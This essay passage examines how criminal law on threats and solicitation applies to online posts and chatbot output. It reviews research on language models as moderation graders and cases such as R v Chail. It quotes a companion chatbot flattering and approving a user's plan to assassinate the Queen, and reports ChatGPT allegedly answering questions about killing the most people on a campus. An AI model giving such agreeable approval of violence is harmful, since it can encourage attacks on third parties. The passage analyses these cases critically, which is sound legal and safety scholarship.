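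Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by December 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*), but it is still reviewing its "death to" rule. In the report's appendix, Meta moved the recommendation to explain and refine that rule into its long-term category, with the next update due in early 2027, four years after the Iranian decision.

### How often Meta is wrong

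On 7 January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, estimated that one or two in ten of the company's removals might be mistakes. Meta was then removing millions of items a day. It announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and fraud, and that it would generally wait for a user's report before acting on less serious violations.

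Kaplan's estimate implies a precision of roughly 80% to 90%, averaged over every kind of rule. Precision for threats could be much higher or lower. When the Oversight Board asked Meta how accurately it enforced its violence policy in Farsi, Meta gave only a partial answer. The estimate also does not measure recall, because it leaves out the real threats that Meta failed to remove.

Meta later reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. But a company that removes fewer posts will usually make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgment has not improved. To know whether the change was worthwhile, one would also need to know how many more harmful posts stayed up.

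Meanwhile, Meta is trying to make its software more accurate. In its response to the Iranian case, Meta said it had used automated scores to restore posts that it was probably wrong to remove. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company has begun using more advanced AI systems for enforcement. Better models may recognise more jokes and slogans, but a model that accurately applied the "death to" formula would still have removed the Iranian cartoon.

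Meta's move towards user reports, which it calls a company-wide shift, affects direct threats and calls to violence differently. The target of a direct threat has a reason to report it and can often explain the history behind it, but people who read a call to violence in a group of sympathisers may not want to report it. James Burger's apparent sympathiser, for instance, was not one of the players who contacted the FBI.

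## Language models asked to apply criminal statutes

Meta's reviewers apply the company's own categories rather than a criminal code. A company could instead give a language model the statute and the post and ask whether the post breaks the law. Researchers have tried this several times since 2023, mostly with hate speech laws, and compared the models' answers with those of people trained in law. The models have mostly done badly, often because they answered a different question from the one in the prompt.

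### Section 130 and 150 invented posts

Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code covers anyone who incites hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group or another section of the population, or calls for violent or arbitrary measures against them. It also covers anyone who violates their human dignity by insulting, maligning or defaming them. In each case the speaker must act "in a manner suited to causing a disturbance of the public peace".

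Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025), in *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?*, asked four models whether German social media posts broke this law. Zufall and others had written the 150 posts for an earlier study to resemble real hate speech. Legal experts had labelled the posts, and so had two groups of laypeople, one given only the statute and the other given a series of simpler questions that led them through it.

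The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If two people each call 90% of posts harmless at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by the largest possible gain over chance. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The legal experts scored 0.79, the laypeople with guided questions 0.48, and the laypeople with only the statute 0.31.

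The models received different amounts of law. Some prompts asked only whether free speech under Article 5 of the German constitution covered the post. Others gave the number of section 130 or its full text. The most detailed prompts split the section into questions and added definitions from court decisions, sometimes with example posts. The researchers wrote six versions of each instruction and averaged the scores:

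| What the prompt contained | Command R+ | Llama 3.1 | Phi-3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Article 5, by number** | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| **Article 5, full text** | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| **Section 130, by number** | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| **Section 130, full text** | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| **Separate questions** | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| **Questions and court definitions** | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
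| **Questions, definitions and examples** | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

No model did as well as the laypeople who had guided questions. Oddly, none did better when given the full text of section 130 than when given only its number.

Ludwig and colleagues found a likely reason by naming the wrong laws in the prompt. When the prompt named section 123, which concerns trespass, Command R+ should have answered no every time, giving a kappa of about zero against the experts' labels for incitement. The kappa was 0.52, higher than when the prompt named section 130. It was 0.41 when the prompt named section 1000, which does not exist. The model was apparently judging whether a post sounded like hate speech and ignoring the section number.

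Supplying the text of the wrong law mostly fixed this problem in Command R+, but not in Qwen 2. Qwen 2 scored higher with the text of section 324, on water pollution (0.34), than with the text of section 130.

The models also gave inconsistent answers. By the researchers' count, Command R+ contradicted itself on 60% of the posts and Qwen 2 on 27% when the laws were named by number. The count included posts that a model found both protected by Article 5 and punishable under section 130, and posts that it found to be neither. But a post can be neither without contradiction, because it could lose protection for another reason, such as defaming one person. The true rates are therefore probably lower, but the researchers did not report the two combinations separately.

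### Calls for violence were easier than hatred

The models handled some elements better than others. Qwen 2 identified the target group fairly well when it could name the group in its own words (0.51), but less well when it had to choose from legal categories (0.31). When given a definition, it recognised calls for violence with a kappa of 0.68, not far below the experts' overall score.

Neither of the two models examined in detail scored above 0.05 on incitement to hatred. German courts require words suited to heightening hostility "beyond mere rejection and contempt", so a grader has to separate strong contempt from hatred. The models were almost as bad at recognising the legal categories of insult, slander and disparagement. The laypeople had also found incitement to hatred much harder to identify than calls for violence.

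This is mildly encouraging for graders that look for threats and solicitation, since a call for violence resembles those more than an insult does. But the separate questions left out one element, disturbance of the public peace. That element depends on who would see a post and how they might react, and an invented post has no audience. Even perfect agreement with the experts would therefore not show that a model could apply all of section 130.

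All four models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so the scores are a poor guide to how well a grader could do today. The test with the wrong section number is still worth copying because it takes little work and shows whether a model is using the law it has been given.

### Earlier attempts with legal definitions

Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023), in *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, collected eleven definitions of hate speech from Canada's criminal code, its provincial and territorial human rights codes, and the rules of five social media platforms. Ten volunteers from law schools judged 488 posts from existing collections of hateful and toxic text and found that only 22 (4.5%) met any of the definitions. Much of the text labelled hate speech in those collections was prejudice that no law or platform rule in the study prohibited.

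After adding more violating posts, some of which the law students wrote, the researchers tested several models. GPT-4 did best, giving the right label to 92.5% of posts, but accuracy is a weak measure here because most of the posts were harmless. A much smaller model got 90.1% right, although its average recall across the three possible labels ("violates", "does not violate" and "unclear") was 33.3%, the same as a program that gave every post the same label would get. The *F1 score* is a fairer measure because it combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. Averaged equally over the three labels, GPT-4's F1 score was 41.4 out of 100.

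GPT-4's explanations were worse than its labels. For a post that called women objects, it cited the Canadian offence of advocating genocide, though the post plainly did not advocate genocide. The law students had cited the wilful promotion of hatred.

For a master's thesis at Utrecht University, de Rijk (2023) turned the Dutch legal definition of a threat into guidelines for annotators. Two people used the guidelines to relabel a Dutch and an English collection of threats, and five programs then learned from their labels. A language model beat the four older kinds of program on most measures. It did not need the text of the law, because the annotators had already applied the legal definition. This approach works if a company can afford to have people label many examples, but the company must relabel them and retrain the program when the definition changes.

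Legal experts don't always agree. Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech According to the Law*, asked three people with training in criminal law, criminology and European law whether 100 hateful tweets could lead to prosecution in Greece, Italy or the UK. The experts spent about three hours studying the laws and seven judging the tweets. Their agreement, measured by average kappa, was 0.42 for Italian law, 0.43 for UK law and only 0.19 for Greek law. Two of them saw no clear racial motive in the tweet "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall", while the third considered the political climate and the reference to the Mexican border, and thought it prosecutable.

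Korre and colleagues then asked two models to place each tweet on a four-step scale from "not prosecutable" to "prosecutable". Without example tweets, adding the text of the law reduced the average error in three of six comparisons and increased it in the other three. The models' average errors ranged from 1.1 to 1.9 steps. The experts' labels imply that a program that always answered "not prosecutable" would have been off by about 0.7 steps. Qwen 2 beat that program in some tests with example tweets. The researchers concluded that the models often relied on what they had learned in training instead of the law in the prompt.

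### Twenty threats from a Korean website

Kwon and Kim (2024) got a much better result in *Efficacy of Utilizing Large Language Models to Detect Public Threat Posted Online*. They asked three models to sort the titles of posts on a Korean website into "threat" and "safe", and reported that GPT-4 recognised 100% of the threats and 97.9% of the safe titles.

The study had only 20 threats. The researchers drew 10 of them at random, mixed them with 40 safe titles, and repeated this 25 times, but testing the same titles again adds no new threats. A model that misses one threat in ten still has about a 12% chance of catching all 20.

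The threats were also very easy to recognize. One announced a plan to kill 100 people at Gangnam Station at seven that evening, which nobody needs a legal test to identify as a threat. The safe titles came from a board of popular posts, not from people joking about violence as Paul Chambers did. Kwon and Kim also misread their statistical test, treating the lack of a significant difference from perfect scores as proof of accuracy. By this standard GPT-3.5 was accurate too, although it wrongly flagged more than 18% of the safe titles.

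In each test, one title in five was a threat, a far higher share than on any real website. If one post in 10,000 were a threat, GPT-4 would catch all 100 threats in a million posts but, at its error rate of 2.1%, would also flag about 21,000 harmless posts.

The problem with larger collections of threats is that their labels follow no common definition. In *ThreatCore*, Bruni, Bardazzi and Tesconi (2026) gathered more than 15,000 texts that earlier researchers had labelled as some kind of threat or violence, and relabelled them under a single definition of a threat. More than half did not meet it. In one collection, the category "judicial threat" consisted largely of slogans such as "Lock her up!" The new definition is not a legal one, however. It covers "He needs to be tortured", whereas the American judges in *White* and in Neda Joudeh's case looked for some sign that the speaker would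 personally carry out the violence.

### Written rules and past decisions

Some legal systems rely mainly on codes, while others rely heavily on earlier rulings. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compares the same two approaches for graders, using 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, labelled under its rules. Some prompts contained the written policy and others contained examples of earlier decisions.

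The two approaches were almost equally good. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the best choice of examples. But the examples made grading take about three times as long and cost about three times as much. Bluesky's existing moderation system scored 0.22.

Only 27 of those 1,000 posts broke the rules, so the difference between 0.60 and 0.59 is too small to be meaningful. The reported precision and recall imply that Gemini found about 18 of the 27 and wrongly flagged about 15 others. This accuracy is useful for choosing posts for a person to check, but not sufficient for deleting posts automatically.

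The models flagged far too much when a prompt listed only the names and short descriptions of the forbidden categories. Adding each category's detailed scope and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and improved F1 scores by up to 25%, which is evidence that the models were using the policy text. But when the researchers asked for the rules behind each decision, one model never cited half of the policy's 177 rules, though some of those rules may not have applied to any of the posts.

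Llama Guard, a specialised model that Meta trained to detect unsafe text under Meta's own list of harms, was less flexible. It scored only 0.14 on the random posts, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44. Llama Guard still scored lower than the general model when given Bluesky's full policy. A company that often changes its rules may do better with a general model than with one trained on another company's rules.

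In *The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations*, Bunovska (2026) found that definitions from national laws and platform policies generally steered two small models better than definitions that researchers had assembled from a checklist. The study was a bachelor's thesis that used simple test sentences, so it is only weak evidence that people who write automated graders needn't avoid legal wording.

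### One text, three criteria

A more demanding test keeps the text the same and changes the question. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave four models three separate criteria: whether the wording was harmful, whether the author intended harm, and whether the text itself contained usable help, such as steps for committing a crime.

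The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" should be marked unsafe on the test for intent but safe on the test for usable help, since it contains no instructions. Llama 3.1 marked it unsafe on both. The model also marked a question about which piracy websites to avoid as containing usable help.

In one collection of real conversations with chatbots, some texts called for one label on intent and a different label on usable help. Models got both labels right for only 6% to 17% of these texts. GPT-5.2 did best, at 17%, and it had agreed with 91% of the collection's original labels, which did not separate intent from usable help.

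Another model, GPT-4.1, scored each text on six features, and a formula turned the scores into the labels used as correct answers. Five human annotators checked 200 examples, and their majority judgment matched the labels for intent 84% of the time and the labels for usable help 98%. Errors in the labels are therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures.

This is a serious weakness for companies that grade chatbots, because if a grader always gives the same answer for intent and usable help, the two labels give the company no more information than one would.

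The models also flagged jokes and quotations for their wording, although the criterion ruled this out. These errors resemble the ones involving fiction and quotation described earlier.

### Rewriting the policy without changing it

A grader should change its verdict when a policy becomes stricter and keep it when the policy is only rephrased. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested LLM judges for both, using records of AI agents' actions. Three people checked that the rephrased policies had the same force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default rule and threshold as the originals.

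Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. Rephrasing the policy changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than asking again did. For three of the four models, the most disruptive change was moving an exception from the middle of a rule to a separate list at the top. Between 18% and 43% of the changed verdicts concerned clear cases, on which human annotators had agreed.

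Weng and colleagues conclude that these graders react about equally strongly to real and cosmetic changes. That seems overstated, since the real changes altered several times as many verdicts. Still, a company that rewords a policy without changing its meaning and then sees more flags could mistake the effect of the rewording for a change in users' behaviour. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no extra changes from rephrasing, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

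Some instability remains even if nobody changes the policy. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta found that nine leading models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts after trivial alterations, such as adding a string of random characters to the prompt. The researchers chose uncertain cases, so the rate for ordinary texts is probably lower. The same models changed their verdicts much more often when someone argued with them, which is a reason not to let users argue with the grader.

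### Seven commercial systems

Companies that buy a ready-made grader also get its maker's idea of what is harmful. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems, including OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation tools and general models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the researchers generated 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups by combining "all" or "some", a group's name and a hateful phrase, sometimes with a call for hostility or harm.

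The systems often disagreed about identical sentences. They were more consistent about race, gender and sexual orientation than about groups defined by education, class or interests. A few sentences were compliments that contained slurs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's tool treated the slur as harmful anyway, while other systems gave more weight to the meaning of the whole sentence.

This shows that "an AI flagged it" means little unless one knows which AI. It does not show which system was right, because the products come with different rules. Even one company's products can differ. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.4% of responses in a test on social issues, while GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Some difference is expected, because refusing and flagging are different acts.

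### One verdict or a series of questions

The simplest way to use a legal test is to give the model the rule and the text and ask whether the text breaks the rule. The model then has to identify the rule's elements, decide whether the text meets each one, and combine the results. A wrong answer does not show which step failed.

The alternative is to ask about each element in turn:

1. Someone who understands the law splits it into questions and defines the difficult words.
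2. The model answers each question separately, with "cannot tell" as one of the choices.
3. Ordinary software combines the answers. For a true threat it requires every element. For section 130 it requires a protected group and at least one of several kinds of conduct.

This makes mistakes easier to find, but it can also produce more of them. If a grader recognises each of four elements 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will recognise all four in only about 66% of real threats. If any one of five kinds of conduct is enough, and the grader wrongly detects each in 10% of harmless posts, again independently, it will flag about 41% of those posts.

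In the German study, guided questions made laypeople considerably more accurate but did not help any of the four models. Adding the courts' definitions to the questions recovered at least most of the lost accuracy. The questions about hatred and insults were almost no use unless the model could answer them correctly, and one wrong "yes" was enough to convict.

Separate questions worked better than plain definitions in *Munich_Z@GermEval Shared Task 2025* (Ludwig and Altmann, 2025), but two other prompts scored higher. The task was to sort German tweets by whether they attacked the democratic order, which is not a criminal offence in itself. Averaged over three models, the F1 score was 0.38 with a plain definition of each category, 0.47 with separate questions, 0.53 with definitions and an instruction to think step by step, and 0.54 with examples. The steps the models generated may have been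 better than the ones the researchers wrote.

The models misclassified "Someone should shoot him!" under every method. The official label was "nothing", because the tweet did not clearly refer to a member of the government. Half of the harmless tweets that every model got wrong contained a call for violence of this kind. By contrast, the annotators labelled some tweets subversive for demanding that Angela Merkel go, although the category required a call for force. The models that disagreed may have followed the definition more closely than the annotators did.

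In the experiment most relevant to threats, Bruni and colleagues used a model to extract the actor, the harmful act and the victim from each text, then gave these to the grader along with the text. Three of the four models improved. Phi-4's average F1 score rose from 0.66 to 0.77, and its score for implicit threats, which it had mostly missed, doubled to 0.75. The score of the fourth model, GPT-oss, fell from 0.72 to 0.69. A language model wrote most of the implicit threats, so real ones might be harder to detect.

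The researchers could not try the method on GPT-4o-mini or Grok-3 because the cloud service's safety filters blocked any output that named the violent act. Some models in the German study also refused to answer when the prompt contained more examples of hate speech.

Luo and colleagues compared asking about eleven legal definitions one at a time with asking about all of them together. Asking about them together raised the share of posts GPT-3.5 labelled correctly from 27% to 77%, mainly because it answered "unclear" less often, but its average F1 score over the three labels barely changed.

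So there is no good reason to assume that asking about each element separately will make a particular grader more accurate. A company would have to test both methods with its own model and policy. The better argument for separate questions is that they let a reviewer see which element the grader got wrong and allow for elements that nobody could decide from the text.

### The landlord letter, element by element

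Suppose a tenant tells a chatbot, "Write a letter telling my landlord he'll be sorry," and the chatbot drafts: "Raise the rent again and you'll be sorry. I know which school your children go to." Judging the request, the reply and the letter requires separate questions for each.

*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) had a grader quote the passage it relied on, name the matching item in its instructions and give a one-sentence reason along with its label. The grader agreed with human annotators somewhat more closely than a trained classifier did, although the difference in accuracy could have been due to chance. The comparison doesn't show whether the quotations helped the grader, but they let a reviewer check an answer in seconds.

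| Object | Question | Answer | Evidence, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Request** | Does she ask for a text, an act or information? | A text | "Write a letter" |
| **Request** | Does she ask for a threat of violence? | Not in these words | "he'll be sorry" names no harm |
| **Request** | Does she want to frighten him? | **Cannot tell** | Her purpose |
| **Request** | Is there a real landlord? | **Cannot tell** | It could be for a play |
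| **Reply** | Does it contain what she asked for? | Yes | "you'll be sorry" |
| **Reply** | Does it add anything menacing? | Yes | "I know which school your children go to" |
| **Reply** | Does it give working instructions for violence? | No | Nothing of the kind in the draft |
| **Letter** | Does it identify a target? | Yes | The landlord and his children |
| **Letter** | Does it set a condition? | Yes | "Raise the rent again" |
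| **Letter** | Does it express an intention to commit violence? | Only by implication | The two sentences together |
| **Letter** | Would a reasonable person who knew the circumstances take it as a serious threat? | **Cannot tell** | Their relationship, earlier quarrels, the broken window |
| **Letter** | Is she aware that he might take it that way? | **Cannot tell** | Her reaction to the draft |
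| **Letter** | Has she sent it? | **Cannot tell** | Anything that happens outside the chat |

A reader can answer from the text every question about the reply, which is the only one of the three that the company's product generated. The questions a reader can't answer from the text concern the tenant's state of mind, the landlord's situation and what happens next. They include every question about the mental element of a true threat and most of those about the objective test.

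The software can now judge the reply, the request and the letter separately. It can report the reply as a fault in the chatbot, which mentioned the children without being asked, record no finding against the request, and mark the letter as a possible veiled threat with the context missing. A grader that gave the whole exchange a single verdict might well have labeled it a "threat", and a reader would probably have blamed the tenant for a sentence she did not write.

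Her next message could change several answers. If she writes "Perfect, he'll be terrified", that is evidence that she wants to frighten him and knows how he may read the letter. If she writes "God, no, take out the part about his kids", that suggests she doesn't want to frighten him. The grader should therefore answer the questions again as the conversation goes on, instead of keeping its first label.

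The policy also has to specify what happens when the answer is "cannot tell", since missing context helped Joudeh but can count against a user under section 192 of the Online Safety Act. Otherwise the model will apply a default of its own, which may change when someone rewords the question.

A grader can also overuse "cannot tell", as GPT-3.5 did with "unclear". Before relying on the rubric, a company could test it on pairs of conversations that differ only in whether they contain the missing fact. For example, the tenant might mention in one version that she broke the landlord's window last month. When asked about a reasonable reader, the grader should give a definite answer, with a quotation, for that version and answer "cannot tell" for the other.

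## R v Chail: a chatbot that encouraged an attacker

Unlike the invented letter to the landlord, *R v Chail* is a real example of a chatbot's reply going wrong. On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in a private part of the grounds of Windsor Castle. He wore a metal mask, carried a loaded crossbow, and told the officer he was there to kill the Queen. For about three weeks, he had discussed his plan with Sarai, a companion he had created on Replika, an app for designing and talking to artificial friends and partners.

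Chail pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill, so no court had to decide whether the chatbot's replies broke the law. But his mental state affected his sentence, and the judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence about it. The *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) describe many of Chail's exchanges with Sarai.

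### What Chail wrote and what the chatbot answered

Chail joined Replika on 2 December. The judge summarised most of Sarai's replies instead of quoting them, but BreakingNews.ie quotes the reply to Chail saying he was an assassin, and The Business Journal quotes the reply to his statement about killing the Queen.

| Date | Chail's message | Sarai's reply | If a person had written the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
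| **5 December** | He is an assassin | "I'm impressed… You're different from the others" | Praise for him, but no particular crime |
| **11 December** | He will probably die achieving his purpose | It wants to prevent that, and his purpose is to live | Discouragement |
| **13 December** | Is he mad, delusional or insecure? | It does not think so | Reassurance about his state of mind |
| **17 December** | "I believe my purpose is to assassinate the Queen of the royal family" | "That's very wise" | Approval of a particular crime |
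| **22 December** | Could he go after his target earlier than planned? | That would be all right | Agreement to a change in the plan |
| **24 December** | Tomorrow he will die | It will never let that happen, but they will be united in death | Discouragement and encouragement together |

None of these replies is an order, although the blog Boing Boing (2023) said in a headline that Chail's AI girlfriend had "ordered" him to break into the castle. Chail had imagined three male figures and a female one since childhood, and came to think of Sarai as the female one. He told a psychiatrist that these "angels" had encouraged him but had never told him to assassinate the Queen.

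The charge of making threats to kill rested on a video that Chail sent to his sister and about thirty other people shortly before his arrest, in which he announced that he would assassinate the Queen. He had told Sarai much the same thing, but a chatbot, unlike the friends who watched the video, cannot fear that someone will carry out a threat. One of those friends said the video had terrified him.

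### The same replies from a human friend

If a pen friend had written Sarai's replies, the messages of 17 and 22 December would be the best evidence of solicitation. By then Chail had identified a crime and a victim, and American solicitation law generally covers encouraging a particular crime as well as requesting one. "That's very wise" might be only an opinion, like the abstract advocacy that Justice Scalia said the First Amendment protects. The reply about timing is harder to excuse, because Chail had asked for advice on carrying out the plan and received approval.

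A prosecutor would also have to prove that the friend wanted Chail to kill the Queen. She could answer that she was flirting, humouring a lonely teenager or playing a game with someone who called himself a Sith, after the villains in Star Wars. Replika offered role play, and Sarai had suggested a romantic version on 9 December. The friend could also point out that she had told him his purpose was to live. She had not offered him money or pressed him to act, and he had raised the subject himself.

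She would have a weaker defence under English law. Under the Serious Crime Act, she could be guilty even if she did not want the killing, as long as she believed that Chail would go through with it and that her words would encourage him. After he had written about hiding his scent and bringing the date forward, she might struggle to persuade a jury that she thought he was joking.

The American incitement test fits the replies poorly. "That's very wise" came eight days before Chail entered the grounds, which is probably too early for the killing to count as imminent. The reply of 24 December came the day before he entered, but the chatbot began it by opposing his death.

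At least one of Sarai's replies could have satisfied the conduct element of solicitation if a person had written it. Sarai still did not commit the offence, because it is not a legal person and had no proven purpose of bringing about a killing. Its replies contradicted each other within a few days, and a simpler explanation than purpose is that the software tended to produce affectionate, agreeable replies whatever Chail wrote.

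### What weight the judge gave to Sarai

The psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic. Dr Brown, his treating psychiatrist, thought he was, but Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, did not. Both saw the chatbot, Sarai, as a possible influence. Brown thought Chail's loneliness and depression made him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. Blackwood thought its supportive programming might have reinforced his intentions, although Chail could tell that he was talking to software. Chail had asked Sarai whether it loved him only because of its programming, and it had replied, "I'm a robot through and through."

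Hilliard accepted that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day. He gave weight to how Chail saw his purpose, his identification with a Sith Lord called Darth Chailus, and his belief that he was communicating through the chatbot with a being he would join after death. But Chail had conceived the plan earlier in 2021, when he was well, and had bought the crossbow on 9 November, so neither the idea nor the weapon came from Sarai.

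The judge sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, beginning in a secure hospital, and a further five years on licence. He reduced each of the three sentences by roughly a sixth for mental disorder. He made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement, which mattered only as part of Chail's illness.

The chatbot may also have helped to end the attack. Chail told the police that while he was hiding in the grounds, he remembered the chatbot telling him that his purpose was to live, and decided to approach the officer. Hilliard accepted this. In Austin's terms, the chatbot's replies had mixed perlocutionary effects, and the reply that apparently mattered most on the day had been sent two weeks earlier. Neither psychiatrist could show what Chail would have done if he had never downloaded the app.

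### A stalker's "best friend"

Chail's conversations survived, so the court could compare his account with the chatbot's replies. In a later American case, the public evidence of the replies is mostly the defendant's own description. Brett Dadig harassed 11 women, many of whom he had met at gyms, and talked about them on his podcast. Ward's *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* reports that he called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend". He claimed it had told him that God's plan was for him to build a platform and that "haters" were sharpening his voice. Prosecutors wrote in the indictment that he "viewed" these replies as encouragement to continue the harassment.

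None of the quoted replies mentions stalking, and many aspiring podcasters could receive the same advice without harm. Even if a human friend had written them, they would not amount to solicitation, because they don't urge a particular crime. There would be no need to consider the friend's purpose. The replies would look much worse if Dadig had first described following women to work or breaching their protection orders, but the published quotations don't show whether that happened.

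Dadig pleaded guilty to 11 counts in March 2026, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, in *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). TribLive reported that his lawyer told the court Dadig had bipolar disorder and had been severely ill. In October a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison. WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026) quotes the judge calling his conduct "profound, outrageous, and inexcusable" and does not mention ChatGPT.

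### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

In Florida, prosecutors are investigating OpenAI as well as the user of its chatbot. The user, Phoenix Ikner, is accused of a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people. According to Central Florida Public Media (2026), investigators have records of him asking ChatGPT about guns, ammunition, and when and where on campus he could kill the most people, and of ChatGPT answering. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, saying in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder."

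Uthmeier relied on a Florida law that treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as equally guilty of it, but only if he intends the crime to happen. If Ikner explicitly asked how to kill the most people, a human adviser who answered could hardly claim innocence, but if he asked when a building was busiest, the adviser might have thought he wanted to avoid a queue. Uthmeier's comparison therefore depends on the exact wording of the questions and on what Ikner had already revealed.

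OpenAI denies responsibility. In Futurism's *The AI Murders*, a spokeswoman says the answers were factual and the information was available elsewhere. That is relevant to how much difference ChatGPT made, but it would be a weak defence for a human accomplice. An accomplice who supplies the victim's address is not excused because the address was in the telephone book.

Florida also sued OpenAI on 1 June. On 28 September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop the company developing new models until it adds safety measures, according to *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026). *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026) reports that he also wants a law punishing companies whose chatbots "engage in crimes". Such a law would have to define when a chatbot engages in a crime, since most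 existing offences require a mental element.

### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

Families have brought civil claims, which usually don't require proof of a criminal purpose. The best-known is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. She argued that the app was a dangerously designed product. The company replied that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

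In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech. She let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, and she treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. *When The AI Says To Kill* (McHugh, 2026) slightly overstates the ruling by describing it as a rejection of this defence. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court considered the question.

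Eugene Volokh, who filed a brief supporting the company, told McHugh that the First Amendment protects people who receive information as well as those who send it. He cited a 1965 decision in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. This is the company's best argument because it doesn't require the chatbot to have a mind or rights. But a user's right to receive messages would not protect a solicitation or a true threat, so courts would still have to decide whether those categories can apply to software.

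An older case suggests how much a mental element can matter. In 1993 James Perry murdered three people using at least 20 instructions from a book called *Hit Man*. The victims' families sued the publisher, and a federal appeals court let the claim proceed. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. AI companies are unlikely to concede that intent, and their terms of use usually forbid criminal use.

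### Whose state of mind?

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed in 2024 that the law treat AI programs as "risky agents" without intentions. Courts would compare a program's behaviour with an objective standard, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies behind it responsible. In Sarai's case, a court would ask whether a reasonably careful company would have released a companion that approved of an assassination. The court would not need to establish the program's intent, and a company could not escape a duty of care by replacing an employee with software.

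The difficulty is the chilling effect that worried the Supreme Court in *Counterman*. A company facing damages for every unreasonable sentence might stop its chatbot from discussing murder with novelists, historians and people troubled by violent thoughts. Ayres and Balkin could reply that a carefully designed chatbot can still produce bad output, but courts would have to keep that distinction even when the harm was terrible.

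Prosecutors could instead look for the mental element in the company. Charging corporations with crimes is not new, although Uthmeier described an inquiry into a language model as "uncharted territory", according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*. His office subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats, which might show what its managers knew about the risk. This approach works best if employees saw a particular danger and ignored it. It works badly for Sarai, because employees could know that a companion app tends to agree with its users without wanting the Queen dead. Such general knowledge might support a finding of negligence, or perhaps recklessness, but not the purpose that American solicitation requires.

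In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Francis Rhys Ward and others propose a definition of intention meant to apply to machines. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is part of its reason for acting. If the outcome were certain to happen anyway, the agent would lose that reason for the action. Researchers can test this by changing the circumstances and watching what the system does. If Sarai would also have called Chail wise for planning to open a bakery, the content of the plan was probably not its reason for praising him.

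Under such a test, chatbots would often not be guilty of soliciting crimes, even when their replies were most dangerous, because they are trained to please users, not to make users' plans succeed. The result also depends on how one describes what the system is doing. The same reply could count as predicting likely text, pleasing Chail or keeping him on the app, and the law has no rule for choosing among these descriptions. A company can still use the bakery comparison to check whether a model's approval depends on what the user plans to do.

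The remaining position is that the output is nobody's speech act. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* traces one version to a 2021 article by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who argued that language models stitch together likely sequences of words without any communicative intent. On this view, "That's very wise" no more approved of Chail's plan than a fortune cookie would have. But the chatbot answered a question about when to attack, which a fortune cookie cannot do. Companies also train chatbots to respond helpfully to what users tell them, so their replies are less haphazard than the comparison implies. Volokh's argument also makes it harder to use this view to remove free speech protection, since a reader can have a right to a text even if nobody meant anything by it.

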